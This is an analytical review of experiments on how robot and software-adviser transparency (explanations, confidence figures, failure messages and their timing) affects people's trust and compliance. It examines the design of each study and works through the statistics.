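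However, "overload" may be the wrong word for the problem. The researchers expected the extra text to make a negligible difference to reading time, and they stress in their conclusions that the added information was ambiguous. Suppose RoboLeader reports a traffic jam based on a ten-minute-old message. The detour is probably unnecessary if jams in the area usually clear in five minutes, but the message's age hardly matters if they last for hours. A participant who does not know how long jams last cannot tell from the message's age whether the detour is needed.

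The cumulative design cannot separate the effects of ambiguity from those of quantity, since the fullest display contained both more text and text that was harder to interpret. An experimenter could test the two explanations by adding a clear line of text for some participants and an unclear line of the same length for others. If both lines increased complacency, the amount of text would be the more likely cause.

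In Experiment 2, the map showed possible trouble on the detour as well as on the current route. Access to the agent's reasons now had little effect on complacency. Adding the time seemed to encourage complacency again, as performance fell and people decided more quickly. These people had more to read, so their faster decisions suggest that they weighed the evidence less carefully. Wright and colleagues interpret short decision times this way. Differences between individuals also mattered more than in Experiment 1.

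The experiments suggest that an agent's reasons are most useful to people who know little about the surroundings. Participants who could see both routes perhaps needed RoboLeader's explanations less. But the researchers varied the agent's reasoning within each experiment and the map information between experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Randomly assigning people to all six combinations in one experiment would be a stronger test.

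Several differences could explain why these results contrast with the uncrewed-vehicle study, where the most transparent display worked best. Mercado's participants used all three levels of transparency and could compare them, while each of Wright's participants knew only one. The convoy task also required participants to search constantly for threats. The timestamps may also have been a poor addition. A warehouse supervisor could face the same problem with a notice that the robot's stock figures are 40 minutes old. Unless the supervisor knows how fast the stock changes, the supervisor can't tell from the notice whether to refuse.

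### After people see a mistake

An explanation might also influence people less once they have watched the robot fail. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) tested this with a two-by-two design that varied the robot's reliability and the depth of its explanations of its reasoning. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), a general-audience account of the work, describes what participants saw and how they reacted.

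Participants watched a simulated infantry squad and a small ground robot cross a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood the situation and acted wrongly. It always reported its actions, the reasons for them and the outcomes it expected, and in some trials it also reported the logic behind its decisions.

People who saw the robot make an error rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, whether or not it gave the deeper explanation. Their ratings of its reliability recovered slowly as it performed without further errors, but for the rest of the trials they were less confident in those ratings than people who had seen no error. They also rated the robot less likable, intelligent and safe. The slow recovery fits the idea that trust depends more on a robot's past performance than on its messages.

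Deeper explanations increased trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Wright suggests they may offset some of the effects of unreliable automation in specific tasks. People may find it easier to judge a robot that sorts sensor data once they know its rules, but knowing why a robot walked into the wrong place does not undo the mistake.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion about transparency than the laboratory's headline suggests. Even the less transparent robot gave its actions, reasons and predictions, so every participant had information from all three SAT levels. The comparison therefore shows only what deeper reasoning adds to an already informative display. A robot that gives no information about itself might fare worse after an error, but this design could not detect that.

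The researchers varied reliability and explanation independently, so they could test whether explaining its reasoning in more depth protects a robot's reputation after an error. It generally did not. But participants only observed and rated the robot, which made no requests for them to accept or refuse. Ratings alone don't show whether a supervisor who has lost some trust in a robot is more likely to comply anyway because checking takes too long, or to refuse sound requests for weeks.

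This may also explain why the results differ so much from those of the first reconnaissance experiment, in which people trusted a faulty robot almost as much as a perfect one. In that experiment, people received the explanation before a decision, which helped them protect themselves from the robot's errors. People who only watch a squad don't get that benefit, and may reasonably give the error more weight than the explanation.

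### A robot that shows its view of its teammate

All of this information concerned the machine, its reasoning or its surroundings. *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019) added robot-of-human transparency. In this doctoral experiment, a simulated robot searched a building while the participant watched the area outside, identified people and vehicles, and warned the robot about intruders.

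With "agent transparency", the robot displayed its current goal, its rationale and the future state it expected. With "team transparency", it also displayed its understanding of the participant's goal, rationale and future state. Lakhmani also varied whether the robot occasionally asked participants to confirm their rationale by clicking an answer. Forty people, mostly students, provided usable data, and each experienced all four combinations in scenarios lasting about six minutes.

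Showing people the robot's view of them had no significant overall effect on any outcome, including correct identifications, reaction time, situation awareness, workload, trust and attitudes to the robot. The result closest to a benefit was on the comprehension and prediction questions, where the differences approached significance (p = .07). But the thesis reports identical test statistics for comprehension and prediction throughout, so one set may be a copying error.

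The robot's questions had more effect. When it asked questions, participants correctly identified an average of 26.49 of 28 events, compared with 26.94 when it did not, and they missed slightly more events (1.15 compared with 0.84). They still found the questioning robot more lifelike, likable and intelligent, so a designer who relied on attitude ratings would have preferred the version that made people perform slightly worse.

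The robot's questions and displays may also have interacted. The questions reduced correct identifications when the robot displayed only information about itself, but not when it also displayed its view of the participant. Lakhmani suggests that the extra display also took time or attention, which cancelled the advantage of working without questions. The statistical support is weak, because F was 3.97, just below the usual threshold of about 4.09 for a study of this size, and Lakhmani ran the same kind of test on about 15 outcomes. If those outcomes were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one result below p = .05 even with no real interactions.

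Robot-of-human information may still be useful despite the lack of an overall effect. Participants already identified about 95% of events correctly, so there was little room to do better. They could also look directly at the people and vehicles they had to identify, and they had little need for a robot to tell them their own goals. Lakhmani thinks they may have looked at the extra display only occasionally.

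Lakhmani varied the robot's questions independently of the display, but showed the robot's view of the human only together with information about the robot. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of adding the robot's view of the human, but not the effect of either kind of information alone. Testing whether the two kinds reinforce or weaken each other would also require a display with neither and a display with only the robot's view of the human.

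The factory study came closer to such a design. Its robot reported on a colleague, whereas Lakhmani's robot told participants about themselves. Lakhmani's robot also never made a request that would have taken up the participant's or another teammate's time, so there was no compliance to measure.

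## Robots that fail in front of people

People who see a robot fail may think less of it but still do what it asks. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, a home companion robot behaved either correctly or faultily and made several unusual requests. Its faults lowered people's ratings of its trustworthiness but did not substantially affect whether they complied. The nature of the request, such as whether a person could undo its effects, did significantly affect compliance.

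People may have kept complying after their trust fell because they could undo what the robot asked them to do. By the rule used earlier, a person should accept a request when p, the chance that it is sound, is greater than (1 − p)·h, where h is the harm of accepting a faulty request. If the person would notice a mistake in time and could reverse it, the harm is only u, the harm of reversing it. An irreversible request with h = 4 is worth accepting only if p is above 80%, while a reversible one with u = 0.5 is worth accepting if p is above 33%. A malfunction that lowers p from 90% to 60% should therefore stop people from complying with the irreversible request but not the reversible one. An experiment with mostly reversible requests would then show a clear drop in trust and little change in compliance.

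This is only a possible explanation, because the requests were so odd that participants may have had little idea of the consequences of a mistake. Such requests also have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can show whether people complied but not whether they should have.

People seem to react differently when the errors are in the advice itself. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in *Science Robotics* in which 50 people made joint decisions with the humanoid robot Pepper. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted people or pushed illogical suggestions. These errors reduced its influence on people's decisions, whether or not it used gestures and eye contact. Some of that reduction may be appropriate, since people ought to reject illogical suggestions. Testing whether errors also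 make people reject good advice would require comparing how often they accept sound suggestions before and after an error.

The timing and severity of an error also matter, at least for trust. *A matter of consequences* reports on 154 people who followed an interactive storyboard and six who met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors damaged trust more when they came at the beginning and had severe consequences. *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot* (2020) included a behavioural test in which people had to decide whether to trust a robot in a staged emergency after it had made severe errors on either the first or the last day. The researchers again linked the loss of trust to the timing of the errors.

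### Explanations after a failure

*Expectations Vs. Reality* (Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a robot that admits its faults keeps more of people's trust, using the humanoid robot iCub and 68 participants. Each player had 20 minutes to find five eggs hidden in a room, for a prize of €7.50, and could touch the robot's torso to get a hint. The robot's hints were correct, but it malfunctioned four times. It wished players luck in a distorted voice, stopped abruptly while pointing, replaced a spoken clue with noise (the clue still appeared on a screen) and finally collapsed and restarted. For half the players, it gave a one-line explanation after each fault, such as that its speaker had some problems.

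The researchers analysed data from 63 players, excluding five for whom the robot did not perform all four faults. Players who heard the explanations asked for fewer hints than the others (an average of 9.7 versus 12.3, p = .04). Once they had a hint, though, they were about as likely as the others to search where the robot pointed. The explanations may have discouraged people from consulting the robot, but they did not reduce compliance.

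Even the difference in how many hints players requested is ambiguous. The group with explanations asked for fewer hints overall but a similar number per egg, and had found fewer eggs by the time of the staged crash. Asking for fewer hints may have slowed these players down, or they may have asked for fewer because they were stuck on earlier eggs. Six of the 31 players with explanations found all five eggs, compared with nine of the 32 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

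Aroyo and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not affect trust, but one of their measures makes this less certain. After the game, players answered four questions about the robot, two of them directly about whether it was trustworthy. The average total was 21.9 out of 28 with explanations and 24.5 without. The p-value was .017, just above the threshold of .016 that the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons. Players with explanations also tended to rate the robot's information as poorer, although both groups received the same hints.

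The explanations may have drawn attention to faults that players would otherwise have missed. Only 22 of the 63 players said afterwards that they had noticed all four faults. Some said that faults are normal in robots and that iCub had kept working. The explanations were about the robot's hardware, which had no bearing on whether its next hint would be right.

The researchers also compared these players with 61 people who had played an earlier version of the game with a fault-free iCub, and found no clear loss of trust. That comparison is weaker because the players with the faulty robot were about seven years older on average and did worse from the start, when the only fault they had encountered was the distorted greeting.

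Industrial robots can fail in obvious ways. In *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025) had 39 people fetch packages with a cobot in a virtual reality warehouse. Each person completed six tasks in random order, and the cobot failed in four of them. In the mild failures, its gripper did not work, and in the severe ones, it knocked over a shelf. After half of the failures, a screen beside the cobot displayed information about the failure and what to do next. The table gives average trust after each type of failure, on a scale from 1 to 6.

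| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Mild failure | 2.79 | 2.93 |
| Severe failure | 2.35 | 2.76 |

Trust averaged 4.04 after tasks without a failure. Failures without a message lowered it by 1.47 points on average, and the message recovered 0.28 points, about a fifth of the loss. The improvement was statistically significant. The message seems to have helped more after a severe failure, but the evidence for that difference was weak (p = .24).

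A successful task apparently raised trust far more than a message did. The tasks came in random order, so many successes followed failures, yet average trust after a success was slightly higher than the 3.91 participants reported before using the cobot. But participants may have been rating the latest task more than the cobot, since their overall trust at the end was only 2.96.

The experimenters told participants to use the cobot every time, and when it failed, participants had to climb a staircase and fetch the package themselves. Glawe and colleagues therefore measured how a message affected people's opinion of the cobot, but not whether it made them more or less willing to follow a request.

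The different tasks may explain why explanations seemed to help in the warehouse but not in the treasure hunt. iCub recovered by itself, so players could ignore its faults. The cobot left its human partner to finish the job, and the screen provided information that was useful at that point. Aroyo and colleagues suggest that explanations would matter more if the robot needed human help to recover.

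The cause of the failure may matter too. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error restored people's views of their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a deliberate choice restored only their views of its ability. This held for both human and robot partners. A warehouse supervisor might forgive a robot that took a colleague's parts because it had miscounted, but not one that took them because it put its own orders first.

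### Explanations before the outcome

A robot can also explain an unexpected action while it is happening. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people followed a four-legged robot on a virtual military supply mission. The robot took the planned route over a bridge in training but left that route in the main mission. It told half the participants that it had found a faster way because the river had dried up, and said nothing to the others. In each group, half the participants reached the destination two minutes early by the new route, and the other half failed the mission because quicksand blocked the riverbed.

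Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at several points. Just after it changed course, the average was about 5.2 with the explanation and 4.0 without. After participants learned the outcome, ratings differed by 0.8 points between explanation and no explanation, and by 1.6 points between success and failure. The researchers had expected the explanation to soften the effect of a bad outcome, but failure lowered trust by about as much whether or not the robot had explained itself. The explanation did not increase workload or affect how well participants counted suspicious barrels during the task.

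The robot in Kox and colleagues' study gave the same explanation whether its route was good or bad, so the explanation could not help anyone tell a good route from a bad one. In the failed mission, the robot had detected a dry river but not the quicksand, so it had only partial information, much like the factory robot. Kox and colleagues describe the explanation as a buffer that protects trust, but in this mission it raised trust just before the robot led the team into a dead end.

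If the effects of explanation and outcome simply add up, the final ratings were roughly as follows.

| | Robot explained the detour | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Mission succeeded | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Mission failed | 4.1 | 3.3 |

People who heard a mistaken explanation thus still trusted the robot more than people whose robot failed without giving an explanation. Their extra trust could be reasonable, because they had learned how the robot chose its route and might know to be wary the next time it proposed crossing a riverbed. A general trust rating cannot show whether people trusted the robot because they understood it better or because they were too easily reassured.

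The transparent robot also gave spoken updates throughout, while the other robot was silent, so speech alone might have raised trust. Kox and colleagues argue against this because the routine updates made no difference during training. This is reasonable, but a voice could still be more reassuring when something unexpected happens. A third group whose robot announced the turn without giving a reason would test this.

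Participants had to stay close to the robot, so the researchers could not measure compliance. They suggest that in practice a robot should ask permission before departing from a plan. The robot would then be explaining a request that people could refuse. But if greater trust made people more willing to approve the detour, the explanation would make them more likely to accept the quicksand route as well as the safe one.

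Nesset, Robb and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in HRI*, looked at trust and decisions separately. Their robot triaged a suspected Covid-19 patient arriving at a hospital. The effect of its errors on trust depended on how transparent the interaction was, and people made better-informed decisions about their health when transparency was high. The finding about decisions is more relevant to appropriate compliance than a trust rating, although better-informed people won't necessarily follow the robot. For example, a patient who learns that the robot has misread a symptom may have good reason to ignore its advice.

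### Why timing matters for faulty requests

Information can stop a supervisor from accepting a faulty request only if it arrives before the decision. Researchers have often provided it afterward, or have given people no decision to make.

| Experiment | When the information arrived | Could people still refuse? | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | With the request | Yes | Compliance |
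| Scout robot with a faulty camera | With each recommendation | Yes | Compliance and correct decisions |
| Kox and colleagues | During the detour | No | Barrels counted |
| Aroyo and colleagues | After each fault | Yes, for later hints | Hints requested and followed |
| Glawe and colleagues | After the failure | No | None |

Explaining one failure can warn a supervisor about the next. Suppose a robot makes k faulty requests for the same reason, and a supervisor without any information would accept them all. A perfectly effective warning with each request would prevent all k mistakes, while a perfectly effective explanation after the first mistake would prevent k − 1. The explanation is nearly as good if k is ten but prevents none if k is one. If every fault has a different cause, explaining one may not help the supervisor catch the next.

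The factory robot's requests all have the same blind spot, so a single good explanation could protect a supervisor for a long time. But nobody may notice the first mistake. After an unnecessary transfer, the robot has its part and completes its order, while the full bin in the main store sits unused. The robot has not dropped anything or collapsed, and it cannot explain a mistake it has not detected. Explanations given only after failures would therefore miss this kind of fault, so a myopic robot needs to disclose its limits in advance.

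Aroyo and colleagues cite an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which warnings about possible failures did not reduce trust. This may reassure designers who worry that warnings will make people distrust a good robot. Kox and colleagues cite research on automated driving in which explanations strengthened trust more when given before an event than after it. Both findings are about trust, so they do not show whether early information helps people refuse the requests they should refuse.

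Aroyo and colleagues propose testing "predictive transparency", in which the robot announces a malfunction before it happens. To isolate the effect of timing, an experimenter could give one group information before each decision, another the same information after the outcome, and a third none. The robot would need to make both sound and faulty requests. If the early information worked as intended, it would lower acceptance of the first faulty request, while the late information could only affect later ones.

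### Complying without trust

Even when people are free to refuse, their compliance may have little to do with trust. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they would obey an unfamiliar robot and then asked why, without mentioning trust. In one scenario, the robot told them to follow it during a fire alarm. In another, it asked for their driving licence or other identification, and in a third, it asked them to unplug another robot's internet cable.

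In a pilot study, 46 people watched videos of a small wheeled robot and a larger, partly humanlike one. In a separate online study, 50 people said whether they would comply with the robot, first without knowing who was responsible for it and then if a specialist, such as a fire marshal, had deployed it. The table shows the percentage who said they would comply.

| Scenario | Small robot, video | Humanlike robot, video | Online study | Online, specialist responsible |
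|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow during a fire alarm | 79% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over identification | 38% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug a cable | 88% | 66% | 32% | 44% |

Nearly everyone in the online study would have followed the robot in a fire, but many did not describe this as trust. One participant wrote that "my only option is to follow". Others said they would take a chance on the robot rather than stay in a burning building.

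Such a person can comply while thinking the robot is probably wrong. If the benefit of following a correct robot is 20 and the harm from following a wrong one is 1, following makes sense whenever the robot has more than about a 5% chance of being right. A fault that lowered this chance from 90% to 10% would destroy most people's trust, but should not change what they do.

In a well-known evacuation experiment by Robinette and colleagues, participants saw a guide robot perform badly but still followed its directions in a simulated emergency. Researchers often cite this as evidence of excessive trust. Weerawardhana and colleagues object that people in danger may feel they have no choice but to follow a robot. They add that Robinette's team asked participants whether using the robot meant that they trusted it, which could have suggested the answer.

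Participants also filled in missing information. Some assumed that the robot asking for identification worked for building security, and others compared the robots with ones in films. They said that signs or an email announcing that robots worked in the building would have made them more willing to comply. A supervisor in a real warehouse already has this kind of background, since an employer who assigns a robot to a team implicitly vouches for it. Students in an experiment may likewise comply because they assume the experimenter wants them to.

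More information did not always persuade people. In another online study, 50 people rated several assurances the robot could give, including statistics, a colleague's example and its reason for asking. Repeating the instruction received the most top ratings for the fire and the cable, while giving the reason received the most for the identification check. However, a different assurance had the highest average rating for both the fire and the cable, so the evidence does not support a firm ranking.

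These studies measured what people said they would do. The percentages for the cable scenario differed between the videos (66% to 88%) and the online study (32%), which is a reason not to take them literally, although the participants and methods also differed. People may also not know their real reasons, and some probably invented a reason after deciding. Still, their answers show that an experimenter cannot treat compliance as a direct measure of trust.

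Weerawardhana and colleagues think the identification scenario is the best of the three for studying trust, because people have something to lose and can easily refuse. The factory supervisor's decision is similar in both respects. But if refusing would stop the robot's work and upset a manager, supervisors might comply for the same reason as people in a fire. Asking supervisors for their reasons as well as a trust rating would help identify such cases.

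### What people take in

An experimenter can add a message to a robot's display but can't ensure that people understand it. Glawe and colleagues acknowledge that some of their participants may not have read the screen properly. If so, the average effect of the message understates its effect on people who did read it. For example, if only half of the participants read the message and it had no effect on the rest, the average gain of 0.28 points would correspond to a gain of 0.56 points among those who read it.

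In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire for perceived transparency, or how transparent a robot seems to an observer. They had people rate 64 statements on a seven-point scale, then narrowed the list with factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that vary together. The final version measures explainability (whether people understand why the robot acts as it does), predictability (whether they can tell what it will do next) and illegibility (how hard its actions are to make out).

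Researchers tested the transparency questionnaire in English, German and Italian, using online videos of robots. When they made a robot more or less transparent, questionnaire scores changed more than ratings of trust and acceptance did, as scores on a useful measure of transparency should. If a display didn't change compliance, researchers could use the questionnaire to check whether it had also failed to make the robot seem clearer.

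A reviewer of the validation study pointed out that most of the illegibility questions were negatively worded, so they might form a group only because of their wording. The researchers tested a model that grouped all the negatively worded questions together, but it fitted the data poorly in all three languages, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, the questionnaire did not work in exactly the same way in each language, and nobody in the validation met a robot in person. People who have to work beside a robot, or answer its requests, may judge its transparency differently from people watching a video.

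People can also give a robot a high score when they have misunderstood it. Participants who heard about the dried-up river might well have found the robot very clear, even when its explanation was wrong. In the follow-up to the scout robot experiment, explanations made people feel they understood the robot better but made them worse at identifying the broken part. Researchers therefore need to test comprehension as well, for example by asking a factory supervisor whether the robot has checked the main store.

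The questionnaire's three aspects all concern the robot. A message that a human colleague is overloaded could change a supervisor's decision without making the robot seem more predictable or easier to understand. A researcher who used only this questionnaire might then conclude that the supervisor had not taken in the message. To check, the researcher would also have to ask the supervisor how busy the colleague was.

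## Software advisers and pooled results

A software adviser has no body, so people cannot see it make physical mistakes, such as dropping a part, and know it almost entirely by its advice. This makes software advisers useful for studying compliance, because a researcher can give one person 200 recommendations in two hours and knows which are faulty. The researcher can then score acceptance of sound advice separately from acceptance of faulty advice, which the factory and ship maintenance experiments did not do.

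### Explaining the adviser or showing its confidence

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied two ways of making an adviser transparent. Students steered a ship on a screen to avoid colliding with another ship, and a program called Caskade advised them to turn left or right. The program based its advice on how far apart the ships would pass, how far the student's ship would go off course, and the collision rules, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship.

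In Experiment 1, the researchers told all 72 students beforehand that the program accounted for the collision rules. An earlier version, which Wickens and colleagues tested in 2020, did not, and students often refused its advice to turn left. With the new version, students accepted 72% of the correct recommendations to turn, up from 66% of turn recommendations in the earlier study. They accepted 68% of the wrong advice, down from 85%.

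The explanation may have helped by preventing students from counting the rules twice. If the program ignores the rules, a student who is advised to turn left has good reason to hesitate. If the program already includes the rules and still recommends turning left, the other features must outweigh them. By contrast, the supervisor learns from the warehouse robot's disclosure that the main store is not yet in the calculation and still needs attention. From either message, people can tell which of their own knowledge to add to the advice.

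The evidence for this benefit is weak, however. Experiment 1 had no control group, and the researchers changed the program as well as the instructions. Students may have accepted more advice simply because it now agreed more often with the rules they had learned. Pharmer and colleagues also give two figures for compliance with left turns in the earlier study, 63% in their introduction and 48% in their results. Compliance with correct left turns in the new experiment was 61%, well above 48% but slightly below 63%.

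The claim about performance has a similar problem. The abstract links the explanation to better performance, but the general discussion describes the passing distances as equivalent to those in the earlier study. The students also weren't very selective, accepting 72% of sound advice and 68% of faulty advice. Caskade was right in 28 of 32 turn recommendations, so by the accuracy formula the students made the better choice about 67% of the time, compared with 87.5% if they had always complied.

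In Experiment 2, half of the 56 students saw a confidence figure with each recommendation, and the other half, the control group, did not. The figure made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Students who saw it accepted 76% of sound advice and 61% of faulty advice, compared with 75% and 51% in the control group. The difference for faulty advice could easily be chance (p = .27), but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The reported test implies a 95% interval for that difference from about 7 points lower to 26 points higher among students who saw the figure.

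Both groups had read that the program considered the collision rules. The experiment therefore tested what a confidence figure adds for people who already have an explanation, not which of the two works better. A fair comparison of the two would randomly assign people to an explanation, a confidence figure, both or neither.

The faulty advice in Experiment 2 may also not have been faulty. According to the paper's table for these trials, students who followed the wrong advice passed the other ship at 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. Larger distances are safer, so unless the table has the two rows reversed, following the wrong advice was safer than rejecting it. The program also took efficiency and the rules into account, but these would have to matter a great deal to make up for such a difference.

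### When confidence can change a decision

A confidence figure is worth showing if it might change what someone does. When accepting wrong advice is as harmful as rejecting right advice, and a person has no other evidence, advice is worth accepting if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Caskade's stated confidence ranged from 65% to 80%, so a student who believed every figure and had no other evidence should have accepted every recommendation. That is also the best policy without the figures.

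The quality of the advice varied more than the figures indicated. Caskade was right about 59% of the time at its lowest confidence, 73% in the middle range and always at its highest. Students may also have recognised the difficult situations themselves. Averaged across both groups, they accepted 81% of recommendations in easy situations, 73% in moderate ones and 64% in difficult ones.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested confidence information in a task with more decisions. Their 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also learned whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these levels meant 90% and 60% accuracy, which matched the program's actual performance.

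The students used this information. When the program was highly confident, they accepted 91% of sound advice and 36% of faulty advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of sound advice and 26% of faulty advice, and took longer to decide. But their greater trust when confidence was high and greater caution when it was lower roughly cancelled out, and students with confidence information made no better decisions overall than those without it.

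At the higher level, the students may even have been too critical. They refused 64% of faulty advice and 9% of sound advice, a ratio of about seven to one. When advice is right 90% of the time, selective compliance is more accurate than accepting everything only if that ratio is above nine to one. The students were right about 88% of the time on these missions, but would have been right 90% if they had accepted all the advice.

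Seeing the aid's confidence did help pilots deal with ice forming on the aircraft in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*. As Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the aid's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. Many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy on average but meant they also rejected advice that was right.

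To see how much this difference matters, suppose that each level of confidence is equally common and that refusing wrong advice always means making the right choice. With the pilots' aid, a person who accepted all the advice would be right 57% of the time, and accepting only high-confidence advice would raise this to 82%. With the vehicle adviser, the same change would lower accuracy from 75% to 65%.

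In the 2018 experiment, the scout robot's teammates were in a position more like the pilots', because an injury delayed them far more than putting on protective gear did. A robot's confidence figures are therefore most likely to help when some are low enough to make refusing its advice worthwhile.

### Following a reliable aid into error

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested a software adviser that showed reasons for its advice instead of its confidence. Participants moved a ship around a screen and watched how six other ships responded, to work out which one was hostile and whether it was hunting or shadowing them. From the sixth move, the program highlighted the ship it rated most likely to be hostile. Half of the 126 people in the analysis also saw a sentence explaining the choice, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them for 13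 of the last 15 moves.

This sentence could in principle have helped people judge a particular recommendation, because a ship that has shadowed somebody for 13 of 15 moves is more suspicious than one that has done so for 8.

The highlighted ship was the right one 87% of the time, and people also chose the highlighted ship 87% of the time. This looks like perfect calibration, but they followed the program in 71% of the trials in which it was wrong. To produce an overall rate of 87%, they must have accepted about 89.4% of its correct recommendations. If there had been only two possible answers, the share of correct decisions would have been

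0.87 × 0.894 + 0.13 × 0.29 ≈ 0.82

The measured accuracy was 75%, within the expected range of about 72% to 76%. People had to name one of six ships and one of two kinds of behaviour, so somebody who rejected a wrong ship could still choose another wrong one. Those who found the right ship named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. If this rate was the same for everyone, people who accepted a correct recommendation gave a fully correct answer in about 72% of all trials. Those who rejected a wrong recommendation could add at most another 3.5 points.

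People would have done better by always choosing the highlighted ship. With the same skill at naming behaviour, they would have been right about 81% of the time. They refused 29% of the wrong recommendations and about 11% of the correct ones. That ratio is less than three, but with an aid this reliable it would need to be nearly seven for refusals not to lower accuracy. The program still raised accuracy by about 25 points compared with the unaided trials at the start.

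The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, the number of moves people made or compliance. People followed 74% of wrong recommendations with an explanation and 68% without one (p = .39). The reported test is compatible with anything from an 8-point decrease to a 20-point increase in this rate, so the experiment does not show that explanations are harmless. The explanations raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale.

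The participants probably read the explanations, because they paused for an average of 2.3 seconds when the first one appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds before the previous move. Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering the ships' movements left people little mental capacity for using the text. The explanations may also have been redundant, because people already recognised a ship's behaviour well once the program had drawn their attention to it.

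### Accepting more good advice without catching more bad advice

The vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much information the program displayed about its reasoning. Each vehicle had scores for speed, fuel use and how easily an enemy could find it, and conditions such as rain could change these scores. The less transparent display showed how much weight the program gave each score. The more transparent one added bar charts showing which conditions the program took into account and how they changed each vehicle's scores.

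The program's mistakes resembled the warehouse robot's. It sometimes overlooked a relevant condition and sometimes miscalculated the effect of one. The overlooked condition was always visible on the map, so people with the more transparent display could see that it was missing from the chart. This was like the warehouse robot showing what its calculation included while the supervisor had the stock records open.

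Even so, the more transparent display hardly helped people catch faulty advice. Acceptance of sound advice rose from 86% to 91%, while acceptance of faulty advice fell only from 28% to 27%. The original article's table of averages swapped the two displays' rates for sound advice, an error that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) fixed in *Correction*.

The table below compares four kinds of added information. The figures for sound advice in the hostile ship task are calculated from the reported compliance rates and the program's 87% reliability.

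| Task and added information | Adviser's reliability | Sound advice accepted, without → with | Faulty advice accepted, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship collisions, confidence figure | 75% | 75% → 76% | 51% → 61% |
| Hostile ship, reason for the choice | 87% | 89% → 90% | 68% → 74% |
| Uncrewed vehicles, confidence level | 75% | 88% → 89% | 27% → 28% |
| Uncrewed vehicles, fuller reasoning | 75% | 86% → 91% | 28% → 27% |

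Only the five-point rise in the last row was statistically significant. The students in that experiment already did better than the program because they could compare its advice with the map. They made the right choice about 82.5% of the time with the less transparent display and 86.5% with the more transparent one. Nearly all of this gain came from accepting good advice more often.

Other experiments with similar tasks have had mixed results. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that greater transparency made people worse at rejecting faulty advice and at telling it from sound advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) told participants before each set of missions how reliable the program would be. Transparency then helped people reject faulty advice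 from the less reliable program, but not from the more reliable one. Participants may have examined the reasoning more closely when they expected mistakes. If so, showing a robot's reasoning will help its supervisor least when the robot is usually right, even though the supervisor then has more need of a reminder to check.

People might pay more attention to information they have asked for. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two 2025 experiments with adaptable displays, which let 73 and 88 students choose between the two levels of transparency. The students chose the fuller display in 39% of missions in Experiment 1 and 43% in Experiment 2, although it took no extra time to load. In Experiment 1, 12 students never chose it. Those who varied their choice tended to ask for more information when a mission seemed harder.

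Letting students choose their display did not improve their decisions compared with a fixed display, and in Experiment 1 it was associated with higher perceived workload. But students had little to gain by choosing the fuller display, because it did not improve overall accuracy in these experiments even when it was fixed. In Experiment 1, the fuller display increased acceptance of sound advice from 88% to 92%, but it also made students more inclined to agree with the program in general.

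Experiment 1 also varied the stakes. A wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost students more of their bonus, but this affected neither their accuracy nor how often they asked for more information (40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones). In the earlier work by Loft and colleagues on transparency and decision risk, higher stakes led people to verify the advice more often and reject more of the wrong advice. These differing results make it hard to predict what a supervisor would do when more is at stake. Losing part of a bonus is also a poor substitute for the risk in the factory experiment, where the possible harm was to a colleague's work.

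### Advice or information alone

In nearly all transparency experiments, people see the additional information next to a recommendation. They might study the information less carefully because they already have a suggested answer. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the information from the recommendations in the uncrewed-vehicle task. Three groups, totalling 142 students, received no additional information, a moderate amount or a large amount. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without.

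Recommendations raised students' accuracy from 85% to 89%. The additional information raised accuracy significantly only when students also had a recommendation. However, its effects with and without a recommendation did not differ significantly (p = .28), so the experiment does not show that the information helps only when paired with a recommendation.

Students also had to judge whether the information was accurate, and they were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant, and it fits the suspicion that recommendations make people less thorough. This one-point loss of vigilance is small compared with the four-point gain in decision accuracy, but it could be larger when people are not asked to judge the information after every decision.

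Students who saw the most information took an average of 15.7 seconds to make correct decisions, compared with 19.9 seconds for those who saw a moderate amount, and they reported a lower workload. The amount of text or graphics was therefore not a good guide to the burden. The fuller display showed how each score came about, so students did not have to work it out themselves. A longer message from a robot could likewise save its supervisor time if it includes a calculation the supervisor would otherwise have to do.

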